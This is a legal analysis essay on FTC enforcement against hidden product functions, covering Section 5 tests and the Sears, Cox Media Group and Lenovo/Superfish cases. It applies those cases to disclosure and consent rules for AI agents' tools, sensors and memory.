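# What enforcement against hidden device functions implies for AI agent disclosure rules

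## Hidden functions and the laws used against them

A hidden function is something a product does, or can do, that nobody told its user about in a way the user would notice. For example, in February 2019 Google announced that its Nest Secure home alarm would start taking voice commands. Owners learned from this that the alarm had always contained a microphone, which the published specifications had left out. A component like this, which is present but switched off until someone activates it, is a dormant function. Since 2009, regulators, mostly American, have acted against makers of software, televisions, toys, cars and phones over hidden functions.

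An AI agent can have hidden functions too. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, with limited supervision. Suppose a woman asks one to move a dentist's appointment. She knows that it will open her calendar and email, but nobody has told her that it also captures an image of her screen every few seconds to find the right buttons, and stores a note that she is probably being treated for gum disease. A month later, that note affects the answer she gets to a question about insurance.

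Her calendar and email account are tools, which are external functions an agent can call, like a browser, a payment service or a command line. The screen capture is a sensor, meaning any input through which an agent observes a person or place, such as a microphone, a camera or location data. The note is part of the agent's memory, which is the information about a user that it keeps and uses in later sessions, including what it has inferred. An owner of the Nest alarm could have found the microphone by unscrewing the case. The agent's user cannot find its functions by opening a device, and its provider can add a tool or extend the memory overnight without touching anything she owns.

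### The two tests under Section 5

Most of the American cases rest on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. Deception and unfairness are separate offences, each with its own test.

The maker of a hypothetical bedside lamp prints on the box that the lamp "senses when you fall asleep" and dims itself. The lamp does this with a microphone, and the maker sells a log of the bedroom's sounds to an advertising company. A paragraph deep in the online terms of service mentions "acoustic data" and "partners".

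The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out three elements of deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a particular group, such as children, a reasonable member of that group. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The agency need not show that the practice actually misled anyone.

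The lamp probably fails on all three. The words on the box are true, but a reasonable buyer would expect a motion sensor and is unlikely to imagine an advertiser holding a log of the bedroom. The paragraph in the terms does not protect the maker, because under the 1983 statement fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression, and a sale that begins with a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. The FTC presumes materiality where the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the missing information.

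That presumption may protect privacy less than it appears to. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, argued that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product, unlike price or function, so statements about it may be less likely to be material. Christopher Mufarrige directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection but was giving his own views. An agency that shared them would want proof that buyers care, and the 1983 statement lists acceptable kinds: a reliable survey, credible testimony, or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. Such proof should be easy to find for a microphone in a bedroom but might be harder to find for an agent's note about gum disease.

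A practice can be unfair without any misleading statement. The FTC (1980) described the test for unfairness in a letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote the core of it into the Act. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

For the lamp, the FTC could easily show that buyers can't reasonably avoid the harm. A buyer could in theory hire an engineer to test every lamp before buying one, but the 1980 statement treats that as too expensive to expect of anyone. The balance of benefits also favours the FTC. The dimming is a benefit of the microphone, not of selling the log. The sale might make the lamp cheaper, but the FTC also weighs the cost of a remedy, which here could be one more line on the box.

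The case could fail on the injury requirement. Under the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and distress ordinarily does not count. The FTC would have to rely on a footnote under which a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, can be substantial. A log that shows when a house is empty might qualify, but unease at having been recorded probably would not.

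### Three kinds of hiding

How a company hides a function goes a long way towards deciding which test fits.

The lamp's maker mentioned the function only where nobody looks. This is the most natural ground for a deception case, because the buried statement can be compared with a prominent one. An agent's provider does the same if it advertises "help with your appointments" and discloses the screen captures only in the terms of service.

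If the box reads only "bedside lamp", the maker has *never mentioned the function*, and the deception case becomes much harder. According to an endnote to the 1983 statement, not every omission is deceptive, even when the information would have helped consumers. *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (Ohlhausen, 2017), issued in the case against the computer maker Lenovo, limits deceptive silence to two situations. One is the half-truth, where a seller says something accurate but leaves a false impression uncorrected. The other is silence that falsely implies a product is fit for its ordinary use, as when a dealer sells a normal-looking car that cannot go faster than 35 miles per hour. The FTC must pursue any other omission as unfairness, which carries a heavier burden of proof. Ohlhausen reasoned that every product has an enormous number of details that some buyer might want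 to know, and that disclosing them all would help nobody.

A lamp with a secret microphone still gives light, so if fitness for use is the standard, the maker's silence about the microphone may not be deceptive, and the FTC would have to prove injury instead. Terrell McSweeny, the other commissioner in the Lenovo case, would have read consumers' ordinary expectations more broadly than Ohlhausen did, but neither view binds a court. This is the most awkward gap in the law for agents, because an agent that secretly captures the screen may do its job very well, perhaps better than one that doesn't capture it.

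A company can also *add the function after purchase*. Suppose the lamp had no recording function when it went on sale, and an update a year later turned a part meant for voice control into the sleep sensor. The box was accurate on the day of sale, but the buyer has already paid and can no longer choose a different lamp. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014), a survey of the agency's privacy cases by two law professors, lists retroactive changes among the practices the agency has attacked as unfair. Users of agents are more exposed to such changes than lamp buyers, because a provider changes agents on its own servers and the user has nothing to install or refuse.

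### What a consent order is and whom it binds

Very few of these disputes reach a judge. They usually end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company that signed it. According to the FTC's overview of its enforcement powers (2025), the agency issues a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The company can fight the complaint before an administrative law judge, or it can sign a consent agreement without admitting liability and give up its right to judicial review. The FTC publishes the agreement for comment, normally for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final.

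The terms of an FTC order are fairly standard. *FTC Consumer Protection Orders* (Villafranco and deLorimier, 2025) lists a ban on the alleged conduct; a wider ban on related conduct, which lawyers call "fencing in"; duties to notify customers, keep records and report on compliance; and often a payment. Privacy orders may also require a company to delete data, run a company-wide privacy programme and undergo periodic compliance assessments by an outside party.

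Since 1995, the FTC's administrative orders have expired after 20 years, while federal court orders last indefinitely. A company that signs an administrative order in 2026 will be bound by it until 2046, even if it sells different products by then. Villafranco and deLorimier, who defend companies against the FTC, think such long terms discourage innovation and propose terms of five or ten years.

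A consent order binds only its parties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) confirms. Legally, it works as a contract and not as a precedent. The FTC can penalise outsiders who knowingly copy a condemned practice, but only after it has fought a case to a decision and issued a cease-and-desist order. A settlement does not meet that condition, so a consent order with a television maker cannot lead to a fine for the developer of an AI agent.

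Companies still study the orders. By 2014 the FTC had issued more than 170 privacy-related complaints, but Solove and Hartzog found only one resulting judicial opinion, so lawyers read the orders instead. One practitioner told them he read every order as soon as it came out, because the allegations showed him what the FTC considered illegal and the terms sometimes showed what it considered good practice. Solove and Hartzog conclude that the settlements amount in practice to a common law of privacy, a body of rules that grows case by case. A lawyers' commentary on the Lenovo settlement, published on JD Supra, makes the more modest claim that even if such orders are not precedent, makers of software and connected devices should look to them for best practices.

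FTC settlements are probably best read as limited guides to what Section 5 requires. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a data security case against a hotel group, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the FTC's authority to sue. But the judges agreed with the company that earlier consent orders "were of little use to it" (as quoted in a commentary on JD Supra) in working out what Section 5 specifically required. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* that the settlements probably contain different rules from those courts would have developed, because the FTC's process differs so much from ordinary litigation.

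The FTC's orders also reflect a selection effect. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that in data security his staff would not bring the Commission a close case. If that holds for hidden functions, the orders come from clear violations and reveal little about how close cases would be decided. The orders can also be reversed. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews, and in December 2025, under new leadership, it reopened the order and set it aside. Mufarrige defended the reversal by arguing that the original complaint had no basis in law. A consent order is good evidence of what the FTC was prepared to allege at a certain date and of what one company preferred to a lawsuit, but weak evidence of what a court would decide.

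### Why a first violation often costs nothing

Section 5 carries no fine for a first violation. If the FTC wins an administrative case against the lamp's maker, it gets an order to stop. If the maker then breaks that order, it faces civil penalties. The maximum was $46,517 per violation in 2022 and has risen with inflation since. Facebook, for example, paid the FTC a $5 billion penalty for breaching an earlier order.

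For about four decades the agency had a way around this. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it go straight to a federal court for a "permanent injunction", and from the 1980s courts read those words as also allowing them to make defendants repay customers or give up profits. Scott Tucker, a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, challenged that reading in the Supreme Court. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the justices held unanimously that an injunction applies to future conduct and that Section 13(b) gives courts no power to award money for past conduct.

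The FTC's remaining route to monetary relief is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC must first complete an administrative case and obtain a final order. It must then bring a second suit, under Section 19, within three years of the violation, and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A maker whose terms mentioned "acoustic data" could argue that its conduct did not meet that standard.

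The ruling affected privacy cases less than payday lending cases, because most companies in the FTC's privacy cases already paid nothing, as Solove and Hartzog found in 2014. But the ruling does make the sums in these cases a poor guide to how serious the conduct was. A large payment may only show that the company was already under an order, or that the FTC could use a statute with its own penalties.

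### The other laws in the cases

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is such a statute. It requires online services aimed at children under 13 to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's personal information. The FTC can seek penalties for a first breach, so if the lamp were a nursery night-light with an app for children, its maker could owe money at once. In 2025 the FTC used this law against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, alleging that it let a third party in China collect children's data without their parents' consent.

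States have their own deceptive-practices laws, and state officials often follow the FTC's reading of Section 5 when applying them. Many of these laws allow penalties from the first violation, and many let customers sue, which Section 5 does not. California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, goes further by requiring covered businesses to tell people, at or before the point of collection, what kinds of personal information they collect and why. Failing to give this notice is itself a violation, whether or not the omission was deceptive.

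German law regulates the device itself. It forbids anyone to make, sell, import or own a transmitter disguised as an everyday item if the device is particularly suited to eavesdropping and intended for it. Disclosing the function in the terms of service would not help the lamp's maker in Germany, and its customers might have to get rid of their lamps.

Product certification requires manufacturers to disclose to a regulator before the sale. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a model in the United States, and its application must describe every device, including software, that changes how the emission controls work. Omitting one is an offence even if no driver would have cared about it.

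## Consent buried in the terms of service: Sears in 2009 and Cox Media Group in 2026

From April 2007 to January 2008, the American retailer Sears offered customers $10 to join an online "community" and install research software. The software recorded nearly everything they did on the internet. Sears described this accurately in a licence agreement that customers had to accept, but the FTC still alleged deception. In 2026 the agency again refused to treat accepted terms of service as consent, in a case against the advertising seller Cox Media Group over a listening service that did not exist.

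### Signing up for "My SHC Community"

According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2009), Sears showed a pop-up box to 15 of every 100 visitors to sears.com and kmart.com. Sears used the box to invite them to join My SHC Community and leave an email address. Sears did not mention any software in the box or in the linked privacy policy.

Visitors who left an address received a long email, mostly about surveys, chats and other ways to give their opinions. Sears wrote midway through the fourth paragraph that members would download research software that "will confidentially track your online browsing". The email said they would learn more about the software during registration and could remove it at any time. Sears would pay the $10 only if they kept it for at least a month.

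A "Join Today!" button led to a page that repeated the benefits but didn't mention the software. The next page was a registration form with fields for name, address and age, followed by a "Privacy Statement and User License Agreement" in a scroll box that showed ten lines at a time. The description of the software began at about the 75th line. Benjamin Edelman counted 2,971 words over 54 screens of the box in his January 2008 critique, *The Sears "Community" Installation of ComScore*. On the tenth screen, he found the admission that the software monitored "all of the Internet behavior".

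To continue, customers had to tick an empty box, declaring that they had read and accepted the agreement and that everyone else who used the computer had agreed to it. The last page explained how to install the software but not what it did.

The software then ran constantly in the background without showing an icon. It sent Sears's servers a record of the sites people visited and the text of secure pages, including bank statements, drug prescription records and library borrowing histories. It also collected details of web-based emails, such as the sender, recipient and subject line. Sears wrote in the licence that it tried to filter out passwords and card numbers.

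Outside researchers exposed this well before the FTC acted. Benjamin Googins of the software company Computer Associates criticised the installation in December 2007, and Edelman then traced the software to the market research firm comScore by inspecting its network traffic. A Sears vice-president, Rob Harles, replied to Googins that the company "goes to great lengths to describe the tracking aspect". Edelman pointed out that customers could not easily have looked the software up, because Sears called it "VoiceFive" in the email and "our application" in the licence, while the installation prompt named a third company, TMRG.

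StopBadware, a project that published warnings about harmful software, classed the program as "badware" in its report *My SHC Community* (2008). It withdrew the warning in February 2008, after Sears and comScore improved the notice and made the program visible while it ran, although the monitoring was as aggressive as before. StopBadware objected to the hiding, and the FTC took much the same approach.

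### Why an accurate licence did not protect Sears

The FTC alleged that the software worked "substantially as described" in the licence, and did not claim that anything there was false. The deception was that the email used the phrase "online browsing", while the full account was in the scroll box. A customer who read only the email might picture a list of shopping sites, and few would have expected the tracking to include their prescriptions. Edelman thought that novices might expect Sears to track them only on its own sites, since the research was for Sears.

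This is the half-truth described in the previous section. Sears put the facts that would have corrected the false impression where hardly anyone would read them. The FTC alleged that those facts would have mattered to people deciding whether to install the software. It charged Sears with deception and did not try to prove that the tracking had injured anyone.

Sears had a defence that it never put to a judge. Its customers had volunteered, knew that some tracking would take place, and had declared that they had read the agreement. Contract law often holds people to terms they accept without reading. But Section 5 is stricter about fine print, and a seller that hides the important part on the tenth screen can expect most consumers to miss it. The FTC found the disclosure inadequate even though Sears had not ticked the agreement box in advance and each customer had to take a deliberate step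 to agree.

The theory depends on what Sears had stated prominently. The FTC objected to the omissions "in light of the representations made", chiefly Sears's statement that it would track online browsing. If Sears had mentioned tracking only in the licence, the FTC would have had to rely on vaguer promises, such as "always on your terms and always by your choice", or argue unfairness. The case therefore applies most directly to a provider that describes an agent's access mildly in its advertising and fully only in its terms.

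### What the order required

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2009) requires Sears to give notice before a consumer downloads or installs any tracking software. The notice must appear on its own screen, before the licence agreement. It must list all the types of data the software will collect and state whether they may include financial or health information or anything from secure sessions. Sears must also explain how it may use the data and whether a third party may use them, though it need not name the third party.

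The order requires a notice that an ordinary consumer will see and understand, and on a screen the notice must be "unavoidable". Lawyers usually call this a clear and conspicuous disclosure. The consumer must then agree by clicking a clearly labelled button or link that Sears has not pre-selected. This is affirmative express consent, meaning specific agreement that a user gives through an action after such a notice. Sears's customers had acted to give their agreement without seeing such a notice.

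Under the order, Sears had three days to stop collecting data from existing users and five days to destroy what it had collected. Sears also had to post a notice on the community's website for two years and help people remove the software. Sears paid nothing and admitted no violation. The order runs until at least August 2029.

None of this was very new in 2009. Edelman had pointed out a year and a half earlier that the FTC's settlements with Direct Revenue and Zango, two distributors of advertising software, already called for disclosure before any licence and separate from it. Those settlements did not bind Sears, but anyone who had read them could have predicted most of its order. Hunton's *Sears Settles FTC Enforcement Action Regarding Consumer Tracking*, a law firm's note to clients, similarly advised other companies to disclose substantial tracking early, outside the long agreement,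 and to get an opt-in. The FTC later alleged that Upromise, in 2012, and Compete, in 2013, had described basic web tracking while their browser toolbars collected far more, and it again required express consent.

### When the order caught shopping baskets

Critics often object that strict notice rules catch harmless functions along with harmful ones, and the Sears order did. It covered any software that Sears used to monitor, record or transmit information about activity on a consumer's device, or about data stored there, and it counted phones as devices. This definition fit the research software, but it also covered almost any app a retailer might want to release.

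An app needed a separate notice and express consent if it remembered the contents of a shopping basket or collected a delivery address the customer had just typed in. Sears's website could track customers with cookies without notice or consent of this kind.

In October 2017 Sears asked the FTC to narrow the definition. It argued that nobody negotiating the order had foreseen how important mobile apps would become to retailers. It also argued that app platforms now controlled privacy disclosures, and that the order put Sears at a disadvantage against competitors who could skip the extra screen.

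The FTC agreed in February 2018. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* exempts software that tracks only:

- its own configuration;
- whether it is working as represented;
- consumers' use of the program itself.

Sears must still give notice and get consent for anything broader, such as an app that tracks people across other apps. The FTC reasoned that unnecessary consent requests can also mislead people, because some will assume the app collects something unusual. It declined to rely on the platforms' privacy controls.

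Many of the twelve public comments opposed the change. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, complained that Sears had not shown that it lost any customers because of the notices. The FTC replied that it did not need such proof.

The best criticism came from Consumers Union, Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Digital Democracy, which did not oppose a modification. Their *Comments of Consumers Union, Consumer Federation of America* (2017) argued that the exemption for "use of the program" was too loose. People who write in Google Docs expect Google to save their work online, but users of Microsoft Word would probably be surprised to learn that Microsoft was collecting every keystroke. Yet both companies could describe what they collected as information about the use of a program. The groups wanted to exempt only collection that consumers would reasonably expect and that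 was necessary for something they had asked for.

The FTC rejected this wording because it would have required consent for services customers had not requested but might welcome, such as recommendations based on past purchases in the app. The agency also said the exemption would not cover keystroke logging, since the data must relate to a service the consumer expects. But that limit appears only in the FTC's explanation. The exemption itself refers to "use" and does not mention expectations.

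So the objection was correct about the 2009 order, and the problem affected Sears for more than eight years. But it is an objection to the order's broad definition, not to requiring notice. The FTC exempted the harmless cases and kept the notice requirement for the kind of tracking that had led to the complaint. It could also have started with a narrower definition. When the consumer groups pointed out that its order against the television maker Vizio had no exemptions, the agency replied that the order needed none because it covered only viewing data.

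Sears's third exemption would be a poor model for AI agents. An agent works inside its user's other accounts, so its provider could describe almost anything the agent accesses there as "use of the program". That would include the screen captures and the note about gum disease in the earlier dentist example. The consumer groups' wording works better because opening the calendar is expected and necessary for moving the appointment, but keeping a note about the woman's health is not.

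The narrower wording has the drawback that the FTC identified. If the agent remembers past visits so that it can suggest a check-up unprompted, the provider would need consent for that memory. Requiring consent seems reasonable when the memory concerns health, but rather burdensome when it records only that she prefers mornings.

### Active Listening

Cox Media Group owns local television and radio stations and sells advertising services to small businesses. In 2023 it began selling "Active Listening", a service supplied by MindSift, a New Hampshire firm that worked with 1010 Digital Works in Wisconsin.

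According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Cox, the company told customers that AI could pick out relevant conversations overheard by phones, televisions and smart speakers. A business could claim a territory with a 10- or 20-mile radius and receive a weekly list of people who had spoken about needing its product. "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," Cox wrote on its website. When customers doubted the service could do this, Cox told its staff to name Amazon, Google and Samsung among the sources of the voice data.

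The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. Cox was reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup. The lists covered people all over the country, and only a fraction of them lived near the paying business.

When some customers asked whether the listening was legal, Cox assured them that consumers had "opted in". It explained that consumers "may not realize it", but when they "download apps", they accept terms that allow access to their microphones. The FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift attributes the same explanation to that firm, which also gave Cox a statement that all its data came from people who had "explicitly opted in". The two claims conflict, because someone who does not realise that she has agreed to something has not explicitly opted in to it.

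The FTC announced settlements with all three companies in May 2026. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and MindSift and 1010 Digital Works $25,000 each, towards refunds for Cox's customers. The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the means to deceive by supplying misleading sales material. A company that supplies tools for AI agents could face the same charge if it gave agent developers false claims about its data practices to pass on to users.

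The orders became final on August 26, 2026 and last 20 years. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) notes that none of the companies admitted wrongdoing. The orders forbid them from misrepresenting their services, their use of voice data, their ability to target a particular area, or consumers' consent.

### What a statement about a nonexistent function is worth

In its complaint against Cox, the FTC commented only briefly on accepting mandatory terms, writing that Cox had relied on "purported consent buried in the terms of service". The agency was blunter in its May press release, stating that people who click through terms they have to accept have not opted in to anything so invasive, or to a company's use of voice data from their homes. It added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have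 violated Section 5.

These statements do not create a binding rule. The alleged victims were the small businesses that bought the service, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) treats the case as one of "AI-washing", or false claims about AI. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists the claim about consent as one of several false statements to those customers. That claim would have been false under almost any view of terms of service, because Cox collected no voice data and did not obtain anyone's consent to collect it. The FTC could therefore bring the case without deciding when accepting terms amounts to consent.

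The FTC's final *Decision and Order* against MindSift forbids the firm from misrepresenting consent but does not define consent or require the firm to obtain it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the agency to require affirmative consent and data deletion in its orders against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The FTC (2026) refused because, it said, no eavesdropping had taken place. It explained that it had imposed such requirements in earlier cases where it alleged that companies had actually collected personal information secretly or illegally. The agency also rejected the group's suggestion that its orders implied that an eavesdropping service would be lawful if the seller advertised it accurately.

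A statement about an imaginary product also lacks the facts that would decide a real case. The FTC did not specify whether a working service would have been deceptive or unfair. That might depend on what people saw when they installed each app, who received the recordings and what harm followed. In the Sears case, the FTC could examine every screen, and it attached copies to its complaint.

The FTC made no finding in the Cox case about consent from any real user of a listening service, so PPC Land, which covers the marketing industry, overstates the agency's position by calling it a "consent finding". The position is better evidence of what the FTC would allege if someone built the service. A Commission with entirely different members made a matching allegation against Sears 17 years earlier, about a real product. The principle that accepting general terms is not opt-in consent to invasive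 tracking therefore rests mainly on Sears, and Cox is evidence that the FTC still held it in 2026 and would apply it to AI and voice data.

The Cox statement adds a concern about choice. Sears's customers could have turned down the whole programme and lost only $10, so their problem was that they did not see what they were agreeing to. The phone users in Cox's sales pitch had to accept the terms to use their apps, so even those who found the microphone clause could not refuse it and keep the app. A provider could cure the defect in the Sears case by disclosing an agent's screen captures in large type on the first screen, but users who had to accept the captures along with everything else would still have no separate choice.

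## Third-party software installed before sale: Lenovo and Superfish

The customers in the Sears case installed the tracking software themselves, but in August 2014 Lenovo, one of the world's largest computer makers, began selling laptops in the United States with an advertising program already on them. The program, VisualDiscovery, came from Superfish, a company in Palo Alto, California. More than 750,000 Americans bought one of the laptops, and over half of them got the original version of the program, which could read everything they sent to their banks.

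### How VisualDiscovery worked

If a shopper moved the cursor over a picture of an owl pendant on Amazon, VisualDiscovery covered part of the page with adverts for similar pendants from Superfish's retail partners. To do this on every site and in every browser, it ran as a local proxy, a program on the laptop that sits between the browser and the internet, which engineers call a "man-in-the-middle" position.

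Encryption normally keeps anyone in that position from reading the traffic. A bank's website presents a digital certificate to prove it is genuine, and the browser warns the user if the certificate is invalid. A program in the middle has no valid certificate for the bank, so it would trigger the warning.

Superfish got round this with a tool it licensed from another company, Komodia. The tool placed a root certificate in the laptop's operating system, which made browsers trust any certificate that VisualDiscovery signed. When the laptop's owner logged in to her bank, the following happened:

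1. The bank's site sent its certificate, and VisualDiscovery intercepted it.
2. VisualDiscovery gave the browser a substitute certificate in the bank's name, which the browser accepted.
3. The browser encrypted her password with a key that VisualDiscovery could unlock.
4. VisualDiscovery decrypted the password, encrypted it again and passed it to the bank.

She and the bank both saw an ordinary secure connection. According to the FTC, VisualDiscovery could access passwords, Social Security numbers, medical information and emails this way. It sent Superfish only the addresses of the pages people visited, the names of shopping sites, the text beside product pictures, and details identifying the laptop, but Superfish could have collected more at any time.

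The design also exposed people to criminals. VisualDiscovery did not properly check the certificates it replaced, so if someone visited a fake bank site, it could swap the site's invalid certificate for one the browser trusted, and the browser would show no warning. Every laptop also had the same private encryption key, protected by the same password, "komodia". Security researchers cracked the password in less than an hour. Anyone who did the same could forge certificates that all the affected laptops would accept.

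### What buyers saw

Lenovo told buyers nothing about VisualDiscovery before the sale. The first time they visited a shopping site, they saw a pop-up describing the program as one that "lets you discover visually similar products and best prices while you shop". Lenovo had worked on the wording with Superfish. The pop-up had a small opt-out link at the bottom, and clicking the "x" or anywhere else on the screen counted as opting in.

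Owners who found the link stopped the adverts but not the interception. The program had no desktop icon and did not appear in the Start menu. Owners could uninstall it through the Control Panel, but this left the security holes open. To close them, they needed a special tool that removed the root certificate as well as the program.

The FTC alleged that neither the pop-up shown to Lenovo's buyers nor the licence and privacy policy it linked to disclosed the interception, whereas Sears customers could have learned what the software did by reading the full licence.

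### What the FTC and the states alleged

In September 2014 a security researcher told Lenovo that VisualDiscovery was causing problems on encrypted sites. In December Lenovo began installing a second version that did not operate on those sites, but it neither updated the laptops with the original version nor stopped shipping them. Researchers published the program's flaws on February 19, 2015. The next day a federal cybersecurity team issued a public warning, and at about the same time Lenovo stopped shipping laptops with the program. Some shops were still selling these laptops in June.

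The FTC and 32 states announced settlements in September 2017. The FTC made three charges. The first was deception: Lenovo had described the shopping benefits in the pop-up and omitted the interception. The second was that installing such software without adequate notice or consent was unfair. The third, which had no counterpart in the Sears case, was that Lenovo had unfairly failed to check what its supplier was giving it. The FTC alleged that Lenovo:

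- had no written security policy for the third-party software it preinstalled;
- did not adequately assess the risks of such software beforehand;
- never asked about Superfish's security practices or testing, or about the Komodia tool;
- did not require Superfish by contract to protect users' data;
- did not reasonably test or audit VisualDiscovery before installing it;
- did not adequately train the employees who tested third-party software.

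Lenovo's worst failure appears to be not asking about Komodia's tool. Superfish had warned that antivirus companies might flag or block it, but Lenovo approved it without requesting more information. Superfish needed the tool only because Lenovo wanted adverts in every browser, including those that buyers installed later.

The states sued under their own consumer protection laws. Idaho's *Complaint* (2017) repeats much of the FTC's account but adds evidence that Lenovo knew buyers would care. VisualDiscovery was a customised version of an existing Superfish program, WindowShopper, which some consumers had described online as malware. Idaho alleged that Lenovo asked for a new name because of the bad reviews. It also alleged that Lenovo had told buyers about some of the software on its laptops, such as Windows and McAfee's security program, but not VisualDiscovery.

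Lenovo first announced that it had investigated and found no evidence "to substantiate security concerns", according to Techdirt's *The $3.5 Million Check Comes Due for Lenovo*. But its chief technical officer, Peter Hortensius, later admitted in a 2015 interview that the company had "messed up", Caixin's *Lenovo Says 'Fine!' to 2-Year-Old U.S. Trade Complaint* (2017) reported. When it settled, Lenovo said that it disagreed with the allegations and knew of nobody who had exploited the flaws, the AP's *Tech firm to pay $3.5M in settlement over preloaded software* reported.

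The FTC did not show that anyone had exploited the flaws. It noted that some buyers had complained of bank and card fraud within months of purchase, but it did not trace any fraud to VisualDiscovery. It had stronger evidence of lesser harms, such as missing security warnings, slow websites and the time people spent removing the program. The FTC probably did not need to prove a theft, because unfairness also covers practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury.

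### What Lenovo agreed to do

Lenovo neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC made the order final in December 2017, and it will last until at least December 2037.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* applies its consent rules to two kinds of software preinstalled on personal computers for American consumers. The first injects adverts into web browsing. The second sends anyone other than the user certain personal information, including names, passwords, account numbers, precise location, and the contents of messages and files.

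Consent is unnecessary for the second kind if the information serves only to:

- perform a function that the consumer "requests or otherwise interacts with";
- identify the user;
- set up the software;
- analyse its performance.

Aggregated or de-identified information is also exempt. The rules do not cover browsers or security software, nor do they cover phones and computers sold to businesses with more than 1,000 employees. The exemption for requested functions is closer to what the consumer groups wanted in the Sears case than the exemption Sears received two months later, although the phrase "otherwise interacts with" loosens it considerably.

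Before covered software first runs, Lenovo or the supplier must give a clear and conspicuous notice, separate from the licence and privacy policy, and the buyer must take some action to agree. The notice must explain when and how often adverts will appear, what personal information the software will send, and what the recipient will share with others and why. Lenovo must also ensure that buyers get instructions for withdrawing consent and an effective way, such as uninstalling the software, to opt out of, disable or remove all of its operations.

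In its first press release, the FTC (2017) wrote that Lenovo must get consent "before pre-installing" such software. The order is looser and lets Lenovo ship an advertising program as long as it stays off until the buyer agrees.

For 20 years Lenovo must also run a written security programme for nearly all the consumer software it preinstalls, not only the kinds that need consent. It must put named employees in charge, assess risks, test its safeguards, choose capable suppliers and bind them to security standards by contract. An independent professional must assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years. Lenovo must send the first assessment to the FTC, but it only has to keep the later ones and provide them on request. That would be a weakness in a model for audits of AI agents.

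Lenovo paid the FTC nothing and the states $3.5 million, or less than $5 for each affected laptop. Nebraska's share was $59,145.45, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Nebraska Joins $3.5M Settlement with Lenovo over Installation of Hacker-vulnerable Software* (2017).

### When silence is deceptive

The FTC had only two commissioners at the time, Acting Chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and Terrell McSweeny. Both voted for the settlement, but McSweeny wanted the deception charge to cover the pop-up adverts and slower browsing as well as the interception.

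Both relied on *International Harvester*, a 1984 FTC case. WSGR Data Advisor (2017), a law firm's newsletter, recounts the facts. Heat could make the fuel in the company's tractors boil, and if the operator opened the cap, fuel could shoot up to 20 feet. About 90 such incidents caused 12 serious injuries and one death, and the company knew of the danger. The FTC found the company's silence unfair but not deceptive. The fitness-for-use test that Ohlhausen took from the case is whether a product falls below the "irreducible minimum performance standards" that people ordinarily expect of that class of goods.

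Ohlhausen argued that the interception fell below that minimum because it disabled a critical security feature of the browser. She compared the adverts and slowdowns to an annoyingly loud seatbelt warning, which a car dealer does not have to mention. She argued that Lenovo had disclosed the adverts, though not very well, and that people expect advertising software to be intrusive, as the popularity of ad blockers shows.

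McSweeny replied in a statement printed in the Federal Register (2017) that VisualDiscovery altered "the very internet experience for which most consumers buy a computer". She cited a test in which the program reduced download speeds by almost 25 percent and upload speeds by 125 percent. The upload figure cannot be right as stated, because a speed cannot fall by more than 100 percent. It may refer to an increase in upload time.

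The commissioners judged VisualDiscovery by what people expect from different products. For example, a laptop might come with a free weather program that plays a five-second advert before every online video. The program creates no security risk, and the maker never mentions it. This is probably lawful under Ohlhausen's reasoning, because people expect free programs to carry adverts and the videos still play. It is probably deceptive under McSweeny's, because people expect a new laptop to play a video when they click on it.

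McSweeny's argument is stronger here. The buyer chose a laptop and may not know that it has a weather program, so her expectations of weather programs are irrelevant. The popularity of ad blockers also suggests that buyers would want to know about the adverts. The word "advertisement" never appeared in Lenovo's pop-up.

But her approach doesn't handle smaller nuisances well. A trial office program that adds three seconds to a laptop's start-up time also changes the experience, yet few people would call the maker's silence about it deceptive. WSGR Data Advisor suggests looking at what is common in the industry, since buyers should expect some preinstalled marketing software. This would set a limit, but it would also reward manufacturers for all adopting the same hidden practice.

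Under Ohlhausen's narrower reading, the FTC could still challenge the adverts as unfair. In the Lenovo case, the FTC counted slow websites among the injuries in its second charge. But a five-second advert would be a much smaller injury, and the FTC might well fail to prove that the injury was substantial.

Neither commissioner's test would clearly cover a preinstalled weather program that showed no adverts but sent its author the title of every video the owner watched. The laptop would still do its job, like the bedside lamp with a secret microphone, and the owner's experience would not change. An agent's undisclosed memory is more like this program than like Lenovo's pop-ups, so even McSweeny's broader test might not cover it.

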